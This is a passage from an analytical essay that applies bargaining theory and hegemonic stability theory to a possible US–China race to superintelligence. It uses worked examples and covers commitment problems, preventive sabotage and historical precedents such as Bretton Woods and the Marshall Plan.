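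In the simplest version of his model, only two agreements are possible. One gives the leader a share x of each year's benefits, and the other gives it a smaller share y. Each state waits for the other to concede, and every year without agreement costs them c₁ and c₂. They discount future benefits at a rate r. If they don't settle at once, the average delay is:

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

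Fearon works an example in which the winner takes all the benefits, each side loses 5 a year by waiting, and the discount rate is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63% of the time. This is the slowest of several possible outcomes. If the discount rate is only 1%, the same formula gives an average delay of ten years and about a 10% chance of agreement in the first year.

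The discount rate reflects both impatience and the chance that an election, a crisis or a new technology will end the agreement, so a low rate fits a deal that both sides expect to last. Amodei's "eternal 1991" would be an extreme case. For China, bad terms could mean permanent subordination, with no later chance to refuse or renegotiate them. When the terms may last for good, a few more years of deadlock can seem worth enduring to get better ones.

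Fear of the race itself shortens the delay. If the discount rate is 1% but waiting costs each side 50 a year instead of 5, the average delay falls back to one year. Two governments that both expected an uncontrolled race to end in disaster might therefore quickly reach a permanent agreement. The formula uses the sum of the two costs, so a lead shortens the delay only if it raises the rival's cost of waiting by more than it lowers the leader's. If the costs went from 5 each to 1 for the leader and 9 for the rival, the average delay would not change.

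Fearon offers examples rather than a systematic test. Governments usually agree quickly on short-term plans to stabilise a currency, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American side's legal authority to make a deal ran out. Fearon also quotes a June 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles thought the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely. He concluded that the United States should wait, because the bargaining power this gave it "should not be cheaply relinquished".

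Territorial disputes last for many reasons, and Fearon admits that he can measure states' patience only roughly. The restriction to two possible agreements also matters, because the standard models predict immediate agreement when states can propose any division and know each other's costs. If they don't know each other's costs, only some models produce long delays.

In negotiations among many countries, each state has an added reason to settle, because the others may agree without it. In the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled. Amodei's plan to win over most of the world before approaching China relies on similar pressure. That pressure would work less well for rules on the most dangerous AI systems, because an agreement without China would not cover their second-largest developer.

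### When the leader needs the deal less

In Fearon's model, a state has more power in a negotiation when having no agreement costs it less. In a second version of the model, each state knows its own cost of waiting but not the other's, which could be anything from 1 to 2 a year. With a 10% discount rate, a state whose cost is 2 gives in at once, one whose cost is 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one whose cost is 1.1 holds out for about seventeen years. The state that needs an agreement less usually gets its way, but that may take many years.

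The same thing happens in the static model if a lead lets the leader fight a war with little loss. Aschenbrenner's template for victory is the Gulf War, in which the winning side lost very little. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the leader has a 98% chance of winning it and would lose only 0.02 by fighting. War is then worth 0.96 to the leader, so even a deal that gave it the entire prize would add just 0.04. A deal that gave it 0.8 and left the rival 0.2 would be worse for it than war. The leader might still offer such a deal because it thought conquest was wrong, or because its own laws and voters stood in the way, but not because of the rival's bargaining power.

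A lead also affects whether states keep their agreements. In Fearon's second stage, a state can cheat for a while before the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good. A state with a share s of the yearly benefits will keep the agreement only if r multiplied by the time that cheating goes unnoticed is no more than ln[(a + c) / (a − s)], where a is what it gains per year by cheating and c is its yearly cost of having no agreement. The table applies this condition to invented figures, with r at 10% and a at 10. The last column gives the longest time that cheating can go unnoticed before one side would do better to cheat.

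| Leader's share / rival's share | Leader's cost of no deal | Rival's cost of no deal | Longest delay in noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 18 months |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 13 months |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 23 months |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 13 months |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 7 months |

When two sides need a deal equally, a lopsided deal is more fragile than an even one, because the side with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. A lead helps here, because a weaker rival has more to lose if the deal collapses and so will put up with a lopsided one for longer. But if the lead also leaves the leader with little need for the agreement, the leader becomes the side more likely to break it. The even split, though the more generous offer, is then the hardest to sustain, because the rival would have to catch an American violation within about seven months.

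China could still resort to sabotage or a long standoff, the two things that worry Aschenbrenner. If its nuclear deterrent survived, war might cost the leader 0.5 even with a 98% chance of winning. War would then be worth only 0.48 to the leader, less than the 0.5 it would get from an even split. The Chinese government can work this out too, so it would have good reason to build more missiles, protect its ability to sabotage, and refuse any deal that required it to give these up first.

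## Why the weaker side may not trust the offer

The bargaining models described so far assume that the balance of power stays fixed while two governments negotiate. A race to superintelligence would shift that balance, perhaps within months. If a rival expects to be far weaker next year and doubts that the leader will still keep today's promises then, it may reject even a generous offer, and it may sabotage the leader's AI projects or go to war.

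Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) starts from wars that better information would not have prevented. In the 1930s Britain and France made one concession after another to Hitler, partly because they did not know how much would satisfy him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became surer of his aims, which made them less willing to concede. Models in which states fight only because they lack information have a hard time explaining this, since a state in those models always prefers meeting its opponent's demands to fighting once it knows what they are. Powell turned instead to commitment problems, in which nothing can hold one side to a deal that both prefer to war.

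### A bargain that falls apart

Suppose a leader and a rival have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 10 next year, when advanced AI will be producing benefits. If they fight, the winner takes both prizes, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival has a 40% chance of winning this year. By next year, the leader's AI will have cut that chance to 5%.

Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 11 − 0.1 = 4.3 to the rival. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year, the whole first prize. Next year the leader will know that a war is worth only 0.05 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the rival, and will have no need to offer more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to the rival, so the rival does better by fighting.

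Yet both would gain from a settlement they could rely on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.1 = 6.5 to the leader and 4.3 to the rival, so together they expect 10.8 from a war and have 11 to share without one. Any division that gave the rival between 4.3 and 4.5, or 39% to 41% of the total, would suit both. The leader would have to give up all of this year's prize and at least 3.3 of next year's. But next year, an offer of 0.4, or 4% of that year's prize, will be enough to prevent a war. The leader could then keep the other 2.9 without being attacked, and the rival can work this out in advance.

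Fearon identified this problem in 1995. He stressed that it can arise even when neither state is greedy or misjudges the other, because the stronger state will have a reason to ask for more once it can. He also argued that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain.

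Powell turned this into a general condition. Let M₁ be what the rising state can secure for itself by force, M₂ what the declining state can secure, B everything there is to share, and δ the weight that both give to the next round of bargaining compared with this one. Every bargain breaks down if

δM₁(next round) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is the rising state's gain in power from one round to the next, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, with δ at 1, the leader can secure 6.5 this year and 9.4 next year, a gain of 2.9, while peace saves 0.2. Skilful diplomacy could not close that gap, because even if the rival won every concession the leader would make next year to avoid a war, it would get 0.6 instead of 0.4.

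The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell also considers two very patient states that divide a fixed amount between them in every round, and supposes that war would destroy a fraction of everything still to come. If war would destroy a tenth, a shift of just over 11 percentage points in the chance of winning from one round to the next is enough to rule out peace. A sudden shift of 35 points, as in the example, rules out peace unless war would destroy at least 26%. If war would destroy a tenth and the 35 points came in seven steps of five, no step would be large enough to make war unavoidable, though the states might still fight for other reasons. A lead that opened gradually would therefore be less dangerous than one that came from an intelligence explosion.

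A clear lead may reduce disagreement about who would win a war, but that does not help in this example, where the rival fights because both sides know what is coming. A better forecast would only make the rival more certain. Fearon says Blainey's account of war as a product of disagreement is misleading in such cases.

Sarah Kreps sees more benefit in clarity in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could make relations more stable by giving both sides the same expectations. Shared expectations would help with miscalculation, but they would make the commitment problem worse if both sides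 expected one state to dominate.

Fearon thinks that fear of decline has mattered more in history than the temptation to strike first. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia, and fear of decline made them more willing to risk a refusal.

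### How much trust the rival would need

Even a small chance that the leader will break its word can lead a rival to reject a generous offer. In the example, the most generous settlement that the leader would still prefer to fighting gives the rival this year's whole prize and 3.5 of next year's. If the leader broke its promise, the rival would get only 0.4 next year. Peace is then the better choice for the rival only if it thinks there is at least a 94% chance that the leader will keep its promise, and few governments would trust an adversary that much.

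If war costs more, the rival needs less trust. The table repeats the calculation with higher costs and every other figure unchanged. The last column shows how sure the rival must be that the leader will keep the most generous promise it would make at that cost.

| Cost of war to each side | Value to rival of fighting now | Value to rival of peace if the leader breaks its promise | Confidence the rival needs |
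|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 26% |
| 3.4 | 1 | 1 | none |

Once war costs each side 3.4, fighting now is worth no more to the rival than this year's prize, so the rival keeps the peace even if it doesn't trust the leader at all. But it gets nothing next year, because it would probably lose a war then, and at that cost the leader no longer needs to make concessions to prevent one. The rival ends up with 1 out of a total of 11. If the cost rose above 4.4, the rival would not fight even if the leader kept this year's prize as well.

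A cost of 3.4 is almost a third of everything at stake, and a nuclear war could easily do more damage than that. If China's deterrent still threatened the United States with damage on this scale, fear of war would probably keep both governments from fighting. But this peace would differ from the agreement Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe, because the rival would have accepted nothing and would have good reason to keep looking for a less destructive way out. The rival would also be much worse off than under a settlement that bound the leader.

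High costs of war restrain the rival and protect the leader. In the last row of the table, war would leave the leader with only 3.2 of the 11, so the leader would do better to give the rival anything up to 7.8 than to fight. But it would need to give far less than that, so the rival would get a generous agreement only if the leader chose to offer one.

### A breach that nobody can punish

States often keep promises that no court enforces, because a state that cheats loses the other side's cooperation. Fearon explains when this fails by comparing two states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again does not deter them, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate.

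Permanent subordination would put a state in a similar position without killing anybody. If China could never again refuse or renegotiate terms, the United States could break the agreement without penalty. China would still learn from inspections that the United States had broken its promise, but could do nothing about it. Quick detection deters cheating only if the cheater loses something when caught, and a state that would do better without the agreement has no reason to keep it.

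Temporary weakness is easier to accept than permanent weakness. A state that expects to recover in ten years can sign poor terms and renegotiate them later, and the stronger state has a reason to treat it decently in the meantime. If a temporary lead became an "eternal 1991", as Amodei hopes it can, the stronger state would lose that reason. The more lasting a lead American strategists promise their public, the less a Chinese government can count on recovering.

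The United States might keep its word anyway. As Delaney points out, overthrowing or crippling the Chinese government might not be worth it even after the United States had gained a decisive advantage. A confrontation would draw resources away from very fast economic growth at home, end profitable trade and perhaps still put American cities at risk. These are good reasons to expect that the United States would not invade, but they give China less assurance against easier forms of pressure, such as dictating trade terms or using AI to spread political messages inside China, and these may become easier still as AI improves.

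Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive lead, because normal international pressure would no longer work on it. He mentions one possible exception, a rule built into American AI systems that would stop them from helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem for any rising power. The rising state would like to guarantee its future restraint, and its weaker rival would like to accept the guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

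A threatened state could also try to make itself harder to exploit. Fearon notes that if the declining state could commit itself to fight next year rather than accept harsher terms, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight this year. One way to make that commitment would be to automate nuclear launch decisions, for which Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. This could be a rational choice for a government that feared permanent subordination, but it would expose everyone else to the risk of an accidental launch.

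### What the rulers would lose

The example treats each country as having one set of interests. Powell shows that conflicts inside a country can also prevent an agreement, even if the balance of power between the two countries never changes. In his model, a ruling faction takes most of what the country gets and gives another faction just enough to prevent a revolt. The rulers therefore care about keeping power as well as about their country's share.

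Suppose the rulers of the weaker state get 90% of the country's share while they are in office and 10% if they lose office. A war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and the country has a 40% chance of winning it. If the country lost, it would get nothing. If it won, the rulers would have a 95% chance of staying in power. If they signed a deal instead, that chance would be 50%, because the deal would open the country to outside information and influence.

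In this case, the weaker country as a whole would gain from any deal that gave it more than 36% of the prize. But its rulers would need about 62% to be as well off signing as fighting, and the leading country would rather fight than give up more than 46%. No deal is possible, even though many would be better for both populations than a war. If signing did not threaten the rulers' position, they would accept 36%.

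These figures are invented, but they show why the difference between Aschenbrenner's offer and Amodei's matters so much. A guarantee of non-interference addresses the rulers' main concern, if they believe it. A plan to defeat Chinese censorship and help dissidents would lower the rulers' chance of survival, and perhaps no plausible share of the economic benefits would make up for that. Delaney expects China to distrust any American promise on this point, because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests. He adds that most countries put their own sovereignty first, so China would take large risks to protect it. An American president who sincerely wanted to leave the Chinese government alone would also have to persuade it that later presidents would do the same.

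Beijing has publicly objected even to the idea of negotiating on these terms. In Anchorage in March 2021, Yang Jiechi, then the Chinese Communist Party's most senior foreign policy official, told the American secretary of state and national security adviser that the United States was not qualified to speak to China "from a position of strength". He said this would have been true even twenty or thirty years earlier. China was far weaker then, which suggests that he objected to the approach whatever the balance of power.

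The remark is limited evidence about a future AI agreement. Yang was answering critical opening statements in front of reporters, AI was not the issue, and governments often denounce in public what they discuss in private. But it suggests another reason Chinese leaders might refuse an offer. If Washington announced that it was making the offer because China had lost, any Chinese leader who accepted would be doing in public what Yang had refused to do. The same terms might be easier to accept if nobody described them as the result of a defeat.

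### The moment of the offer

Aschenbrenner would make his offer when it becomes clear that the United States will win. In the two-year example, that could be this year or next year. If the rival sees this year that its chance of winning will collapse next year, it still has a 40% chance and knows it will lose most of its power if it waits, so it has more reason to act than at any other time. If it understands this only next year, it will accept almost anything, and the leader will have no need to be generous.

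An offer meant to prevent a last attack therefore has to come during the first year, when the rival can still do damage. Aschenbrenner understands this, since he wants the offer partly to avoid sabotage. The American offer would be sincere at that point because the United States would fear an attack. But that reason would disappear once the danger had passed, and the terms have to last much longer.

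Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that would justify an American race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and put survival first, then rivals have a strong reason to stop the leader by force. If superintelligence would be less decisive than that, China would have less reason to attack, but also less reason to concede. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and also finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, which it attributes more to commitment problems than to poor information.

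An advantage from striking first would make the moment even more dangerous. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike, which Powell treats as another sudden shift in power. Suppose the leader would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 45% if the rival did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. The leader would then need at least 60% of the prize to refrain from attacking, and the rival at least 45%, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal, but he thinks they make other causes of war harder to overcome. AI that was much better at attack than defence, in hacking for example, could have this effect even if neither side had pulled far ahead.

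### Sabotage or war

Researchers disagree about whether a threatened state would act. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect it would. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Rather than wait for that, they write, "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", by covertly degrading training runs or physically damaging data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the standoff would stop any power from attempting a monopoly, and that governments should make it more stable.

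If they are right, a secure lead may be impossible to reach, because the rival would act before the leader had one. Delaney breaks the argument into steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power, and a 60% chance that it would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If the steps are independent, as he roughly assumes, such action is about 42% likely. He also gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which makes the whole sequence about 25% likely. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, but the outcome does depend on several steps all happening.

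The actions Delaney considers vary enormously in risk. China might begin with cyberattacks on training runs, or pay American criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its power supply. At the far extreme, it could assassinate leading researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres or use nuclear weapons. He thinks the milder actions are much more likely. He also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to act, since it cannot hope to compete in AI.

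In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr argues that the threat at the centre of MAIM is not credible. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, because nobody knows which capability should trigger an attack. A state might also become strong enough to block an attack before its rival decided to launch one. Mazarr worries more that both governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

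Some of this disagreement arises because the writers have different attacks in mind. Mazarr is most convincing about missile strikes on a large, dispersed industry. Delaney replies to similar objections that computing power is currently concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that a state can raise the pressure step by step without a clear red line. A small attack would also show how seriously the attacker took the matter. On the evidence available, covert sabotage looks considerably more likely than open war, since it costs less and the victim may be unable to prove who did it.

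The two-year example shows why sabotage could still tempt a state that would never risk a war. Suppose sabotage could keep the rival's chance of winning at 40%. With war costs at 0.1, war next year would then be worth 3.9 to the rival instead of 0.4, so successful sabotage would gain it up to 3.5. Even an attempt with a 30% chance of success would gain it about 1. If war costs were 3.4 for each side, successful sabotage would be worth only 0.6, but an operation that took few resources and couldn't be traced might still be worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage would itself start a war, which Delaney thinks is the main thing that would hold China back.

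The political scientists Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely overall and focus on what would have to be true for leaders to risk it. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the odds rise if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. They rise further if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

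In Aschenbrenner's argument, China must hold similar beliefs before it will accept that it has lost. If Beijing thinks AI is an ordinary technology that will spread through the economy over decades, it has little reason to attack or to accept a settlement, but if it comes to share his view, it has reasons to do either. Import AI describes a related dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could also make a preventive attack more likely.

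For now, China does not seem to hold these beliefs. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr also doubts that such a moment will come. He expects AI to improve unevenly and in many small steps, and he expects its advantages to take years to turn into weapons or products. If he is right about the pace, Powell's condition for unavoidable war would probably not be met, but the United States would also not get the sudden and obvious victory that is supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

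Karl Mueller points out in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could set off an attack on AI projects. A government that wrongly believed it had one year left would reason the same way as the rival in the example.

Mueller describes three ways a state can avert such an attack. It can protect its AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works badly against attacks it cannot trace. It can also reassure its rival, for instance through openness or by sharing technology, so that peace looks better than attacking. Mazarr proposes combining protection and reassurance, with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects while each makes its infrastructure and society more resilient. He concedes that the two countries trust each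 other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone. The "AGI Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published with RAND in 2026 also relies on resilience, and they say it is not a plan for winning the race.

Protection and reassurance can conflict when one state is far ahead. If the United States dispersed and hardened its data centres until China could no longer damage them, China would have less reason to try, and both countries would be safer from a sabotage crisis. But hardening would also weaken the practical motive Aschenbrenner gives for a generous offer. China would have to rely more on American goodwill and would have lost one of its few ways to respond if that goodwill ran out.

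The rival's ability to cause trouble could also produce an agreement sooner. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown, and that its willingness to do so would make Washington readier to negotiate. He notes that a mutual slowdown would still need good verification, or each side would be tempted to break out first. With an early agreement, China would sign while it still had something to bargain with, and the United States would agree to stop short of the decisive lead.

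## Whether a dominant power makes cooperation easier

Fearon and Powell asked how two states would divide a prize. Hegemonic stability theory, developed mostly by scholars of trade and money, addresses who bears the burden of maintaining the rules that many states rely on. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described it as the view that strong international rules develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. It supports the hope that a dominant United States could bring about cooperation on AI more than any other body of theory does, although it was developed to explain cooperation on matters such as tariffs and exchange rates.

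### Who pays for an open world economy

The economist Charles Kindleberger set out the idea in *The World in Depression* (1973), which blamed the depth of the 1930s slump on the lack of a country to stabilise the world economy, since Britain no longer could and the United States would not. A stabiliser keeps its market open when other countries cannot sell their goods, lends when nobody else will, and keeps exchange rates orderly. Economists call the resulting stability a public good. Every country benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing, so each small country is tempted to let others provide it.

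In the benevolent version of the theory, the leader pays for something that everyone enjoys. Suppose stability is worth 100 to the whole world and costs 35 to provide. If ten equal countries each gain 10 from it, none will pay the 35 alone. If one country makes up half the world economy, it gains 50, so it will pay the whole cost and still be 15 better off. The other countries share the remaining 50 without paying.

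In the coercive version, the leader makes other countries pay. With the same figures, it could demand the full 35 from the smaller countries, which would still gain 15 between them. It could also demand 60, which would leave them 10 worse off than if there were no stability. They might still pay, because refusing would bring tariffs or the loss of military protection.

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, was closer to the coercive view. He argued that institutions mainly reflect the interests of their more powerful members, and that a state that grows stronger tries to change the system in its favour until the burden of further change would outweigh the benefit. *Power, order, and change in world politics* (Ikenberry, 2014) summarises his argument that a dominant state usually builds its order after winning a major war. Wealth and technology then spread to other states,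 which eventually want rules that reflect their new strength and have often fought to get them. Gilpin described this as a tendency rather than a law. Like Powell, he thought the danger came from a mismatch between power and benefits.

Gilpin also helped develop a version of the theory that gives more weight to security, which Webb and Krasner (1989) contrast with Kindleberger's in *Hegemonic stability theory*. Kindleberger assumed that all countries want an open economy and fail to get one only because each leaves the work to others. In the security version, a state may reject an arrangement that would make it richer if a rival would gain more, because the rival could turn its extra wealth into military power. This concern about relative gains matters a great deal between the United States and China, but little between France and Canada.

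### Rewards and punishments

A leader can hold an arrangement together by rewarding states that cooperate or punishing those that don't. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) uses a simple model to examine which a dominant state would choose. In the model, two countries have promised to keep their exchange rates fixed. Either can break the promise by devaluing its currency, which makes its exports cheaper and takes output from the other. Each devaluation also causes instability that harms both countries in proportion to their size.

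Suppose each devaluation moves 6 units of output to the country that devalues, and the instability it causes costs the two countries 10 in total. If the countries are equal, each loses 5 from the instability, so the one that devalues gains 1 and the other loses 11. The other can then cut its loss to 10 by devaluing in turn. Both would end up 10 worse off, so neither devalues first.

Now suppose one country makes up 80% of the combined economy. The small country bears only 2 of the cost of instability, so it gains 4 by devaluing. The large country loses 14, but retaliating would raise its loss to 16, so it does nothing, and the small country knows this in advance. The large country would do better to pay the small one between 4 and 14 to keep its promise.

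In this model, equal countries deter each other, while a dominant country has to buy cooperation. Eichengreen points out that the result depends on everyone knowing the costs. A dominant country might punish a small violation to build a reputation, and small countries may need a stable system more than the model assumes. Payments can also encourage countries to threaten to leave unless they are paid.

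The calculation changes if the small country is also a military rival. Suppose the leader expects to lose four units for every unit it pays, because the rival will spend some of the payment on weapons. The smallest payment that would work then costs the leader 16, which is more than the 14 it would lose if the rival broke the agreement. The leader would therefore not offer the rival a payment that would keep an ally in the system.

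### Evidence from money and trade

Britain before 1914 and the United States after 1945 are the standard examples of a dominant power. In both periods, most leading currencies had a fixed value in gold, directly or through the dollar. Between the two world wars, no country dominated, and the monetary system broke down.

Eichengreen found that Britain did less to create the nineteenth-century gold standard than the theory suggests. Britain formally adopted gold in 1821 but remained almost alone on it for half a century. Other countries followed from 1871, mainly because new silver discoveries threatened to cause inflation in countries that used silver. London's importance as a lender made gold more attractive, but Britain did not force the system on anyone.

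Once the system existed, the Bank of England had great influence over it. When the Bank raised its interest rate, money flowed to London, and other European central banks usually raised their rates too. The money came largely from poorer countries outside Europe, which suffered most of the currency crises. So stability in Europe depended partly on weaker countries bearing the cost, as in the coercive version. Britain was also not always the lender that Kindleberger had in mind, since the Bank of England was in the position of a borrower in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907.

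The years between the two world wars provide the best evidence for the theory that a dominant power makes cooperation easier. France and the United States kept raising interest rates to attract gold, and by the end of 1932 they held nearly 63% of the gold in the world's central banks. Central banks' rate increases cancelled each other out, while falling prices and more expensive credit damaged all their economies. No central bank was strong enough to set a rate that the rest would follow. Even so, when Britain's currency came under attack in 1931, Britain quickly borrowed $650 million in New York and Paris. Eichengreen thinks a single strong lender might not have saved the currency.

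The benevolent version fits the years just after 1945 best. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave $11.6 billion under the Marshall Plan to rebuild European economies. It also accepted exports that European and Japanese governments were promoting with special incentives. But Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, suggested that this period may have gone better than the years after 1918 because economists had learned more, because the United States had taken the lead, or both. Eichengreen thinks a leader can play this role only when it is far stronger than its rivals, which has seldom happened. By the 1960s a group of ten rich countries had to organise currency rescues together.

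Webb and Krasner tested the theory against the decline of American dominance. The American share of output among the rich countries of the OECD fell from about 58% in 1953 to about 40% in 1970, and then held steady. In the mid-1970s, Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all predicted that the world economy would become less stable and less open. But world trade kept growing faster than output, 1.45 times as fast in the 1960s and 1.38 times as fast between 1980 and 1987. Tariffs almost disappeared, although other barriers, such as import quotas, became more common.

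Supporters of the theory reply that the United States may still have been a hegemon, because its economy remained by far the largest, or that cooperation may collapse only after a long delay. Webb and Krasner take both possibilities seriously but note that nobody had worked out how long the delay should be. Without an estimate, almost any outcome would fit the theory. There are also only two clear cases of a modern hegemon, too few to separate the effect of dominance from the effects of other changes.

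### Cooperation without a hegemon

Snidal (1985) challenged the idea that only one dominant state can supply a public good in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. In the earlier example, suppose the hegemon declines until it gains only 15 from stability, and two other countries have grown to the same size. None of them would pay the cost of 35 alone, but together they gain 45, so each could pay about 12 and still come out ahead. If one stopped paying, the other two would gain only 30 between them, less than the cost, and would stop too. Each therefore has a reason to keep paying.

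Snidal also argued that weak states may lose under a hegemon, because it can use its power to make them pay. Its decline could therefore leave the group better off, with the benefits shared more fairly. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation need not vanish as a hegemon declines, but they thought Snidal had defended the point badly, and they offered a different model to support it.

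In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepts that American dominance helped to create the economic rules of the 1950s and 1960s, but denies that its decline would end them. Once institutions exist, governments can use them to learn what others are doing, expose cheating and avoid negotiating every issue from the beginning. Institutions are also easier to keep than to build. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers took over the hegemon's role from the mid-1970s.

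These objections weaken the claim that a clear American lead in AI is necessary for cooperation. Two states that each had much to lose from an accident might share the burden of preventing one. David Lake, whose work Webb and Krasner cite, argued that an economic system with two dominant states can also produce cooperation. But most of Keohane's evidence comes from capitalist countries that were allies, so he did not show that institutions can sustain cooperation between military rivals.

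### Winners who limited themselves

A dominant state can also use institutions to make itself less threatening. Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), studied what winners did after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. He argues that winners built lasting orders when they could restrain their own power and make believable commitments.

Ikenberry sees a trade between the leading state and weaker ones. A state is usually at its strongest just after a victory and can expect its advantage to shrink. By accepting rules that limit it now, it can keep arrangements that will still suit it when it is weaker. Other states accept its leadership because the rules protect them from its power and give them a say in its decisions. He thinks this trade worked best after 1945, because the leading state was a democracy and could use international institutions in new ways.

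The trade depends on the winner expecting to decline. A state that thought AI would keep it ahead permanently, as in Amodei's "eternal 1991", would see no need to insure against becoming weaker.

The Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which designed the postwar monetary system, supports part of his argument. Britain was nearly bankrupt and depended on American money, but still won important concessions. The British plan would have created a fund of $26 billion, with the United States liable for up to $23 billion. The American plan proposed a fund of $5 billion, with an American share of $2 billion. The final figures were $8.8 billion and $2.75 billion, close to what Washington wanted. But Britain secured the right for countries to keep controls on movements of capital and to devalue when they faced a "fundamental disequilibrium", which was left undefined. Eichengreen explains that the United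 States also needed an agreement, and wanted it before the war ended. The Americans had little chance to play other countries off against each other.

American restraint had limits. In August 1971 the United States unilaterally ended the dollar's link to gold, after the system had become too expensive for it. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book as a first step but doubts its central claim about institutions that bind powerful states. The events of 1971 partly support his doubts, although the allies did not leave the American alliance over the decision. Ikenberry returned to the argument in *Reflections on After victory* (2019), after the Iraq War and China's rise had tested it.

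Reviewing Ikenberry's book, Roland (2003) notes that it deals with modern states that are not predators. The Soviet Union also won in 1945, and it built its own order in Eastern Europe largely by force. Ikenberry's cases can show what restraint achieves, but not how often winners choose it.

Domestic politics may help explain which winners restrain themselves. In the 2014 collection that Ikenberry edited, Lake argues that liberal democracies have been better at winning acceptance as leaders because their constitutions limit the abuse of power. That should make an American or allied lead less frightening than an autocratic one. It also makes it more serious if, as Amodei worries, AI could weaken those limits.

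### The rival that stayed outside

Advocates of negotiating from strength need a precedent in which a dominant state persuaded its main rival to cooperate, and the international order of 1945 does not provide one. The United States brought in Britain and France, which were allies, and West Germany and Japan, which it had defeated and occupied, and which were in no position to refuse. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, stayed out, even though the American economy was more than three times the size of the Soviet one in 1951.

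In 1947 the United States invited the Soviet Union to take part in the Marshall Plan. The aid was generous, but it would have increased American influence within the Soviet bloc. Moscow refused it and pressed its Eastern European allies to do the same, partly because it did not want outsiders examining and influencing the bloc's economies. The Soviet Union had, however, joined the United Nations, where it could block decisions with its veto in the Security Council.

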